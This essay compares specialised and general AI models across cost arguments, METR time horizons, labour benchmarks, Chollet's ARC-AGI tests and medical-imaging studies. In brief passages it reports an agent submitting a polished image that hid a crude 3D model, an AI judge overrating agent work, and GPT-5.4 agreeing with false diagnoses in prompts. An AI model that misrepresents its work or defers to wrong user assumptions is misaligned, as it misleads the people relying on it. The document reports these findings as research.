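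Its argument about the division of labour is more interesting. People specialise because life is short and nobody can copy a skill out of another person's head. A lawyer who wants to practise medicine has to start again. Developers can copy a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) in moments, and can train one model on both subjects. This adds to the case against Hanson's comparison between AI systems and firms, because much of the reason for having separate specialists has gone. One reader objected that combining what separate models have learned may be as hard as moving code between software projects, where copying the code is easy but making it work is difficult. That is a fair objection to merging finished models, but a weaker one to training one model on everything from the start.

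### Data from many tasks

A better reason to accept the missing premise is that most tasks have too little data of their own. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives the example of a system for writing Shakespearean sonnets. If there were a trillion sonnets, the best method would probably be to train on sonnets alone. But Shakespeare left only 154, so it makes more sense to train a model on English in general and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. Machine translation has the same problem with languages that have few translated texts, and training on other languages as well improves the results for them.

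A single model benefits from pooling examples of skills that several tasks share. Suppose a company has 50 kinds of paperwork and 2,000 labelled examples of each, and all 50 require a model to work out what words like "it" and "the latter" refer to. Separate models would each have 2,000 examples from which to learn this, while a single model would have 100,000. But the single model would still have only 2,000 examples from which to learn the company's rule about which invoices need a second signature.

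Pooling therefore helps most when tasks have a lot in common but little data each, as in much office work. Fraud detection is close to the opposite case, because a large bank has millions of labelled payments, and a model trained on them gains little from earlier training on general text such as novels.

Garfinkel adds two reasons unrelated to training data. A firm that can't predict which tasks will come up may prefer one system that can handle most of them over searching for the right narrow system each time. Several systems working on one job also need coordinating, much as three people cooking a meal spend some effort deciding who does what. Someone who shares Drexler's view could answer that automated AI research will eventually make new narrow systems quick to build and easy to combine. Garfinkel was unsure whether that answer works in the long run.

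### One large cost or many

Barnett turned the case for general models into an argument about the pace of automation. In 2023, he wrote that Drexler's report had given him the impression, perhaps unintended, that firms would train a new model from scratch for each task and that automation would spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. Training a separate model for each task made sense when training budgets were tiny, but it becomes extremely wasteful if adequate performance takes something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because firms would repeatedly pay for much the same learning.

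His thought experiment compares two worlds. In one, automating each task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. In the other, developers spend $999 billion on a general model and can then adapt it to each task for $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | A separate system for each | A general model, then adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
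| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The first task costs the same to automate in both worlds, but the hundredth costs a thousand times less in the second. Suppose the world spends $1 trillion a year on automation. In the first world, it automates one task a year, so 100 tasks take a century. In the second, it automates the first task at the end of the first year and the other 99 within about 36 days after that. Barnett calls this one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson predicted, though he doesn't expect a single AI to take over the world.

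The result depends on adaptation being cheap. If the general model costs F, adapting it to one task costs c, and a separate system for one task costs C, the general route is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds F/(C − c). With Barnett's figures, that happens after the first task. If a separate system cost only $20 billion, it would take 53 tasks for the general route to become cheaper. If the general model and each adaptation cost $500 billion apiece, the general route would still save nearly half the money on 100 tasks, but automation would proceed at two tasks a year, with no jump.

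The thought experiment shows what would follow if tasks shared nearly all of their costs, but it can't show that they do. Adapting a model to a workplace includes collecting the firm's data, testing the results, getting permission from regulators and reorganising the work, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb regard as the slow part. Training a better general model doesn't automatically make any of these steps cheap.

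Generality comes in degrees, and Barnett expected it to grow smoothly with computing power rather than jump. He guessed that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation. He expected the transition to be fast if the true figure was near the lower end of that range. He also expected only a few firms to supply the general models, because the fixed cost of training is high and customers have little use for a model far behind the best.

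### Adding up the cost of GPT-3

Three years before Barnett wrote, an essay proposed measuring whether generality saves money. It began from Garfinkel's remark in a podcast interview that specialised systems often outperform general ones, and that it was easier to build separate programs that each played one Atari game well than a single program that played them all.

The proposed test was to find the best specialised system for each of a representative set of language tasks, then compare the total cost of developing and using those systems with the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, at the same level of competence. If GPT-3 were cheaper, the market would probably favour general systems for language.

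The essay did not calculate whether GPT-3 would cost more than narrow services. It based its verdict on ease of use, which it argued could make GPT-3 the better choice even if it cost slightly more. A programmer using narrow services has to learn different commands for each, whereas GPT-3 takes requests in ordinary English. After seeing a few examples, it can also attempt tasks for which nobody has built a narrow system.

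The point about ease of use has held up very well. OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model as able to follow instructions to fill in online forms, update customer records, organise calendars, analyse scientific data and test websites. Astra operates ordinary software through the screen, so an office may not have to rebuild its systems around it. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model.

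Comparing the costs of specialised and general-purpose models has become harder because many of today's specialised language systems are fine-tuned general models. Both totals would therefore include the cost of training a general model.

### How long a task a general model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the progress of general models with a measure called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, the kind the spam filter used to turn scores into probabilities, to predict the agent's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

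According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent spends on it. The chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

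METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

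The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

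Progress is harder to establish on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

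The kind of task matters more than its length when choosing between general and specialised models. General-purpose models have mostly taken on work that narrow systems never did, such as debugging programs. The time horizons are therefore good evidence that general models can automate new kinds of work, but hardly any evidence that these models displace the classifiers firms already use.

### General models on paid work

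METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. The Remote Labor Index gets closer to the labour market by using real freelance assignments in design, architecture, video, data analysis and other fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says on its *Remote Labor Index* page that the index contains 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200.

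Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had risen to 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. The agent with that rate used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

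The agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time for a project increased, so a time horizon would make no sense here. The agents could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

General models look much stronger on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Epoch AI describes it as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each producing something like a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert ranks the model's work against a human expert's without knowing which is which. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time. Much of the gap between 74% and 15.8% probably comes from differences in the type of work, since a freelance project may require a 3D model or an animation that fits a voiceover, and agents are still poor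 at operating the software for these.

Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the two tests would not mean that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the successors of both, and none met the standard for employees.

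A score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could do without 65% of its staff, because a chart with the right data and a misleading title might earn most of the marks and still need somebody to notice the problem. Even so, it is remarkable that a handful of models can attempt a bathroom plan, a legal memo and a research proposal without anyone training a separate system for each. Most specialised models could not attempt the tasks in these tests.

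### Data that the general model never sees

Defenders of specialised systems point out that a general model's training data does not include a bank's fraud records, a hospital's scans or a company's internal documents. Several readers of *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* similarly argued that even a very capable model needs the context of a particular job, and that supplying this context amounts to specialising it. The author replied that job context is mostly knowledge of who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. Most people become competent in a new job within six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning professional skills that the model would already have.

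The reply is convincing for a job whose context fits into a few hundred pages, because the firm can give the model those pages to read. It fails for a bank with 50 million labelled payments. The bank has to train a model on them, because they won't fit into a prompt and a summary would lose the statistical pattern that makes them useful.

A bank could use its private records either to train a small classifier or to fine-tune a general model. Private data gives the bank an advantage over an outsider selling an off-the-shelf general model, but it does not by itself favour either kind of model.

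### Reliability

A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to what a firm can leave unsupervised. An insurer that lets software settle 10,000 claims a week might tolerate 20 serious mistakes but not 5,000. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, but it is extrapolating from the two levels it can measure.

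The quality of an agent's work can also be hard to judge. For a design project in the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.25%. A firm that used one general model to check another could overestimate the quality of the work in the same way, and paying people to check it would reduce the savings.

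A classifier has an advantage in reliability because it performs the same task every time. Its owner can test it on thousands of past cases, measure its sensitivity and specificity, and adjust the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is. But a firm can test a general model in the same way if it uses the model only for a fixed task, such as sorting claims. The reliability objection is strongest against agents with open-ended assignments, for which there are no specialised alternatives.

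### The price of a simple decision

Price is harder to overcome. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Suppose a bank gives it 1,000 tokens about a card payment and it writes 500 tokens of reasoning before it answers. Each decision then costs 2.8 cents. At a million payments a day, that comes to $28,000 a day, or about $10 million a year. A logistic regression with 1,000 features needs about a thousand multiplications per payment, which cost practically nothing. The same prices hardly matter for a contract, because reading 30,000 tokens and writing 2,000 costs 32 cents, far less than a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

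General models are therefore least suited to decisions that are numerous, simple and worth little each, which are the kind firms first adopted classifiers to make. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an article about a benchmark for the most valuable uses of AI, say that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They expect the impact of AI to become more uneven across the economy. A bank could use a smaller, cheaper general model, and prices keep falling. Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than the version before it. But cheaper computation also makes classifiers cheaper to run, so a general model is worth using only if its decisions are better by enough to cover the difference in cost.

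Barnett had already accepted much of this. He expected firms to fine-tune a general model for a task, then compress it as far as they could while keeping its performance acceptable. A chief executive's job might need a model's full generality, while translation could run on far less computation. Most systems in use would then be specialised, as Drexler predicted. But nearly all would be derived from a few large models, so a fault in one of those models could reappear in thousands of workplaces.

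## The view that skill at narrow tasks says little about general intelligence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to assume that getting better at narrow tasks brings general intelligence closer, an assumption often found in announcements about AI. Chollet later developed a similar doubt into a definition of intelligence and a series of tests.

### The first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It leads people to count any improvement in a program, however trivial, as progress towards real AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree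 was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The comparison works because the monkey does get nearer the moon. But it can't reach the moon by climbing taller trees, so its height is the wrong measure of its progress.

Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people hailed as first steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. The first two fit Dreyfus's complaint well. GPT-3 now looks like a bad example, since its successors do a huge range of unrelated work. But GPT-3 was never as narrow as Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It could attempt translation, summaries and simple code, though it did them all rather badly.

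Dreyfus shows that success at a narrow task does not establish progress towards general intelligence. The inference is fallacious, but its conclusion may still be true. Showing that narrow successes never contribute to general intelligence would take a further argument.

### Skill, and how a system came by it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why people readily infer general intelligence from skill at a narrow task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. Chess skill is therefore a good sign of intelligence in a human. In the 1970s many researchers expected a chess program to need the same abilities, including planning and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue needed none of them, and its builders learned little that applied beyond similar board games. General abilities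 are enough to master chess, but Chollet writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

He describes two ways developers can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent. They can build in their own knowledge of the task, or they can supply more training data. His example of the second is a program that stores every situation it has seen together with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game. But its ability to handle novelty depends entirely on its fixed rule for judging similarity, which more examples don't improve.

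OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, illustrates the same problem in a real system. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones:

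- A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible move doesn't generalise, because nothing can surprise it.
- An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally. It handles new cases of a known task, provided that its training examples covered the possibilities densely.
- A robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly, across a whole category of situations that its makers had not foreseen.
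- Humans generalise to an extreme degree, since they can take on entirely new kinds of task.

Like the cat recogniser, a fraud classifier can get better at local generalisation with more data, but more data would not enable it to learn to settle insurance claims.

### The formula in outline

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In ordinary machine learning, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the frozen network it produces is the skill program. In these terms, a bank's deployed fraud classifier is a product of intelligence, much as Drexler's released software can be competent without continuing to learn.

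For one task and one course of training, the formula is in outline

intelligence = value of the task × GD / (P + E)

The full version averages this over the tasks in the chosen range and over the courses of training that lead to sufficient skill. The other three quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. H(S) is the length of the shortest program S that solves the task.

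P stands for priors, the share of H(S) that the system has before training. E stands for experience, the relevant information the system receives during training, divided by H(S). GD stands for generalisation difficulty, the share of H(S) still missing from the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. If that program also solves the real task, GD is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and that both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.8. The second needs 3.8 because it retains little and has to see the same information repeatedly. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first a score of 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 and the second a score of 0.5/4.0 = 0.125, although a test of their skill would show no difference.

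Extra data can lower the score in two ways. It increases E, and once the examples cover nearly every situation, GD falls towards zero because little is left to generalise to. A classifier trained on hundreds of millions of payments could classify them almost perfectly and still score close to zero.

No general method can find the shortest program for every task, so researchers can't simply compute these scores. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills fully captures the everyday idea, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet says other definitions may be valid and offers his as a useful guide for research.

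Part of his conclusion follows from the definition, because if intelligence is efficiency, skill alone cannot demonstrate it. The rest, that machines can have great skill with hardly any such efficiency, is an empirical claim, and Deep Blue and OpenAI Five are good evidence for it.

### Where the ARC-AGI tests stand

Chollet published a test with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and school knowledge and rely only on what Chollet takes to be innate in humans, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

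For years the test was hard for machines. The best score in the 2025 contest for its second version, ARC-AGI-2, was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goal. General-purpose models could barely play them in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

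By November, the leading models had nearly perfect scores. The table combines figures from the organisers' leaderboard (ARC Prize, *Results*) with scores in the standard set-up from a news report on this year's contest (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, leaderboard | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
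| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The last two columns differ because of the software around the model. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative set-up for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon uses the developer's own tools, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI had already complained in July about models losing their reasoning in the standard set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official set-up, while GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. People keep their train of thought between moves, so the higher scores seem to me the fairer comparison with humans.

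The scores do little to weaken the claim that narrow skill is a poor guide to general intelligence, because the top models are not narrow. A specialised model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached only 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, while four teams passed 85% on the private test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that relied on a general open-source language model. For ARC-AGI-2, agents running on that model wrote small programs to transform the grids, then tested and revised them. This is close to Chollet's 2019 idea of an intelligent system that produces skill programs.

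The scores do weaken Chollet's 2019 assessment of deep learning. He thought the evidence at the time pointed to systems that generalise only locally, like the program that looks up the most similar case. He allowed that later methods might do better, and said that showing this would require measuring how efficiently they learn. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure this by counting actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. Using OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

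Counting actions measures experience within a game but not priors, the other part of Chollet's denominator. He wrote that a test of this kind should not be used on AI systems that start with more knowledge than it assumes. Language models plainly start with more. *ARC Prize 2025* argued that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%, which suggests that their skill came largely from training data.

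This objection also has limits, because Chollet's priors include only information that helps to solve the task at hand. Training on most of the web therefore counts against a model only to the extent that the training data is relevant to an unfamiliar game, and nobody has measured how much of it is. If critics could dismiss every high score by pointing to unmeasured priors, no result could count against their argument.

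A different worry is that the tests are narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of AGI, warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that finds the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related puzzles. The organisers do not call Astra AGI, because their games have fixed rules and definite goals. They plan a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. The worry is less serious because the top models also write software and help to prove theorems.

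### The ladder of generality

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, an idea from their earlier book *AI Snake Oil*. On each higher rung, getting a computer to do a new task takes less effort.

| Rung | What people must do to get a spam filter |
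|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Build a machine that can only sort mail |
| Programmable computers | Reconfigure an existing machine for the job |
| Stored-program computers | Write the rules as software and load it |
| Machine learning | Label examples and choose features, such as whether "prize" occurs |
| Deep learning | Label many examples and let the network find the features |
| Pretrained models | Fine-tune an existing model on a small set of examples |
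| Instruction-tuned models | Describe in a sentence what counts as spam |

Most discriminative models of the 2010s belong on the machine-learning and deep-learning rungs, so specialised learning was a step towards ChatGPT rather than a separate route. Nobody knows how many rungs remain, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that what looks like one may turn out to be several. Language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but one more breakthrough wouldn't necessarily extend this to every task.

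The ladder and Chollet's formula measure different things. Suppose a developer trains a model on trillions of words, and anyone can then get a spam filter by typing a sentence. The model is a rung higher on the ladder because each task takes far less effort. In Chollet's formula, though, much of the information about spam has moved from experience to priors, and the sum of the two may be no smaller. The ladder is more useful to a firm that wants to automate its paperwork, while the formula is more useful for judging how a machine would cope with a problem unlike anything in its training.

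Despite this difference, Chollet, like Narayanan and Kapoor, describes the history of AI as slow progress from hand-written programs that did not generalise to learning systems that generalise locally. All three count inventing machine learning as an advance in generality, but not building another fraud classifier.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish generative AI from predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to particular people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, so that an institution can decide how to treat them. They expect better chatbots to do little to improve predictive AI, because individual lives are hard to predict with any model. Predictive AI is a smaller category than discriminative models, and it excludes systems such as tumour detectors, which detect what is already in a scan.

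The ladder may also lead further than the phrase "normal technology" implies. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems that could take over most of a chief executive's big decisions, and argues that such systems would need to generalise about as well as people do.

### Hanson on broad sets of skills

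In a dispute about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson proposed a simpler test of which successes matter. DeepMind announced the program in 2017. It learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had long debated Hanson on how suddenly AI might advance, treated it as strong evidence for his side. He argued that excellent narrow performance is very suggestive when the components look general, because the same components might then acquire many other narrow skills.

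Hanson answered, "It is only broad sets of skills that are suggestive." He accepted that AlphaGo Zero's components looked more general than Go. But he thought success at one game could not show how general they were compared with what human-level ability across a wide range of tasks would require.

Hanson's test works well on the systems that came next. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, but by 2019 Chollet could find no use of it outside board games. GPT-2, released that year, was mediocre at almost everything, but the range of tasks it could perform made it the better sign of what was coming. Yudkowsky's side had a point about components, though, and it is stronger for methods than for finished programs.

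### No evidence, or weak evidence?

Chollet wrote that mastering a task with unlimited data or built-in knowledge "does not bring us any closer" to general AI. This is a claim about what causes progress. A narrow success that causes no progress towards general intelligence could still be evidence of such progress, if something else causes both.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI will arrive within ten years, then hears that a program has beaten the world champion at a new game. If they think this news was 90% likely if general AI is near and 80% likely if it isn't, Bayes' rule raises their estimate only to 22%. Suppose they hear instead that one system has mastered dozens of unfamiliar games without practising them, and they think this was 50% likely if general AI is near and 10% likely if it isn't. Their estimate then rises to 56%. These numbers are invented,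 but under Bayes' rule the news about the single game would be no evidence only if it were exactly as likely in both cases.

That is implausible because progress in narrow and general systems has shared causes. Mitchell attributes the rise of deep learning to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. These led to gains in image recognition, game playing and protein folding, as well as to chatbots. If image classifiers improve because chips have become faster, language models will probably improve for the same reason.

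Researchers also reuse methods from narrow systems in general ones. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. It contains residual connections, shortcuts that let signals skip layers of a network, which Microsoft researchers had developed for image classifiers two years earlier. OpenAI used a learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation to train a system that could only play Dota 2, and later used the same algorithm to train ChatGPT.

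Such examples make the path look easier than it was, because people remember the few techniques that spread and forget the many that helped with only one task. They also don't show that every improvement in a classifier is evidence about general intelligence. A bank that catches more fraud because it bought another year of payment records has learned about fraud, but AI researchers would have a reason to pay attention if the improvement came from a new architecture that also works on text and images.

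## Whether specialised or general models do the same task better

A hospital choosing software to read brain scans wants the model that makes the fewest mistakes on its own patients, so it can ignore the dispute about general intelligence. The many comparisons of specialised and general models published in 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because the studies use "specialised" and "general" for different kinds of model.

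### The best possible model for one task

In theory, a single-task model never has to do worse than a general one. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* by treating the task as a second input, as Radford and colleagues did when they introduced GPT-2. For any question about a scan, each answer has a true probability. The best conceivable model of either kind would return that probability, so the two would perform equally well.

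Under the same limits, a single-task model may do better than a general one. Suppose a hospital's computers can only run models with up to 100 million parameters. Of the models that size that can answer the hospital's question, only some also do acceptably on a thousand other questions. The best model in the full set must be at least as good at the hospital's question as the best of those more general models. McDermott and colleagues conclude that when a general model does better in practice, the reason must be something other than its breadth, such as greater capacity or being easier to learn.

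This still allows general models to do better in many cases, because nobody can find the best model for a task without data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients with a certain mark on their scans later have a stroke. A hospital that estimates this share from n of its own patients has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9/n. A general model that has learned from other hospitals puts the share at 15%, so its squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025, however many patients this hospital has. The hospital's own estimate is more accurate on average only once n exceeds 36, and for a rare disease it might take the hospital ten years to see that many patients.

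A general model can also make errors because a request is ambiguous, which a single-task model avoids because its training labels define the task. If a doctor asks a general model to "predict readmission", the request doesn't specify whether to count readmissions within 7 days or within 30, and a patient who returns on day 20 counts only under the 30-day definition.

### Three different contests

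People use "specialised versus general" for at least three comparisons:

- A small classifier against a general chatbot. A firm trains the classifier on its own labelled examples and gives the chatbot only a prompt. The result shows whether collecting labels is worth the trouble.
- A domain foundation model against a general one. Both have had broad training, for example one on retinal scans and the other on everyday photographs. The result shows which is the better starting point.
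- A fine-tuned general model against an unadapted chatbot or a model built for the domain. The result shows whether a firm can get specialist performance by adapting a general model.

It is easy to cite one of these comparisons as evidence about another. If a fine-tuned language model beats an unadapted chatbot, advocates of specialised models can cite the result in their favour, but so can advocates of general models, because the fine-tuned model began as a general one.

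### Brain scans

One of the strongest recent results for a specialised model comes from Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*. They trained a model, Neuro-VL, on 911,506 private MRI and CT studies from the University of Michigan's health system, each with a radiologist's report. A study is one examination, which can contain hundreds of images.

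Zhao and colleagues first trained an image encoder to match scans with their reports, using the same contrastive method as CLIP. They then connected the encoder to Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the whole system on 740,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 models had written from the reports.

The test had 31,975 questions with fixed answers, about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it indicated. The scans came from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries and from Michigan patients whom the researchers had kept out of the training data. Neuro-VL beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 16 of 17 combinations of task and data, by an average of 15.9 percentage points. It beat Google's open-weight Gemma 4 by 16.9 points. On children's scans, Neuro-VL scored 89.2%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4.

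Zhao and colleagues also put false assumptions into the prompts. For normal scans, the table shows how often each model avoided reporting a serious abnormality. For scans with a brain tumour or a stroke, it shows how often each model's interpretation fitted the true diagnosis.

| Scan and prompt | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral prompt | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal scan, prompt assumes an abnormality | 95.6% | 64.1% |
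| Normal scan, prompt assumes an abnormality in a named place | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Tumour or stroke, prompt gives the right diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumour or stroke, prompt gives a wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4 did better than Neuro-VL only when the prompt already contained the right diagnosis, which suggests that GPT-5.4 often agreed with the user instead of relying on the scan. Neuro-VL's steadiness may come less from its focus on brain scans than from training examples the researchers added, in which the question contains a false assumption and the answer corrects it. The developer of a general model could add similar examples.

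Neuro-VL is a hybrid, since half of it is a general language model that the researchers trained further. NeuroVFM, an earlier model specialised in brain imaging, scored 23.0 points below Neuro-VL and about 7 points below GPT-5.4. The comparison disadvantaged NeuroVFM, which lists findings instead of answering questions. GPT-5.4 had to answer from that list and could not recover anything missing from it. But MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, also did worse than the larger and more general Gemma 4, so medical training alone was not enough to beat a good general model.

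Neuro-VL's lead over GPT-5.4 is large but may not last. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort and gave it each scan as a series of flat slices, whereas Neuro-VL's encoder processes scans as volumes. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The tests also used past scans and did not measure whether such accuracy changes clinical work.

### Scans of the retina

Training on medical images made much less difference in a comparison of models for eye disease. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) tested RETFound, a foundation model with 303 million parameters trained on retinal images. The other models included some a tenth of that size trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. The researchers fine-tuned all of them on the same labelled eye images, so the study compares the models as starting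 points for fine-tuning and does not cover chatbots.

On 24,000 cross-sectional scans showing eight categories of eye condition, the best small model scored 97.96% and RETFound 97.29%. On 2,264 photographs graded for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, the scores were 99.24% and 99.06%. The spacing of the macular oedema scores implies a validation set of about 530 images, so the gap there is a single image. The researchers reported each model's best score on the validation images over 100 rounds of training, which slightly inflates every result. The safest reading is that the models tied, so having ten times as many parameters did not clearly help RETFound.

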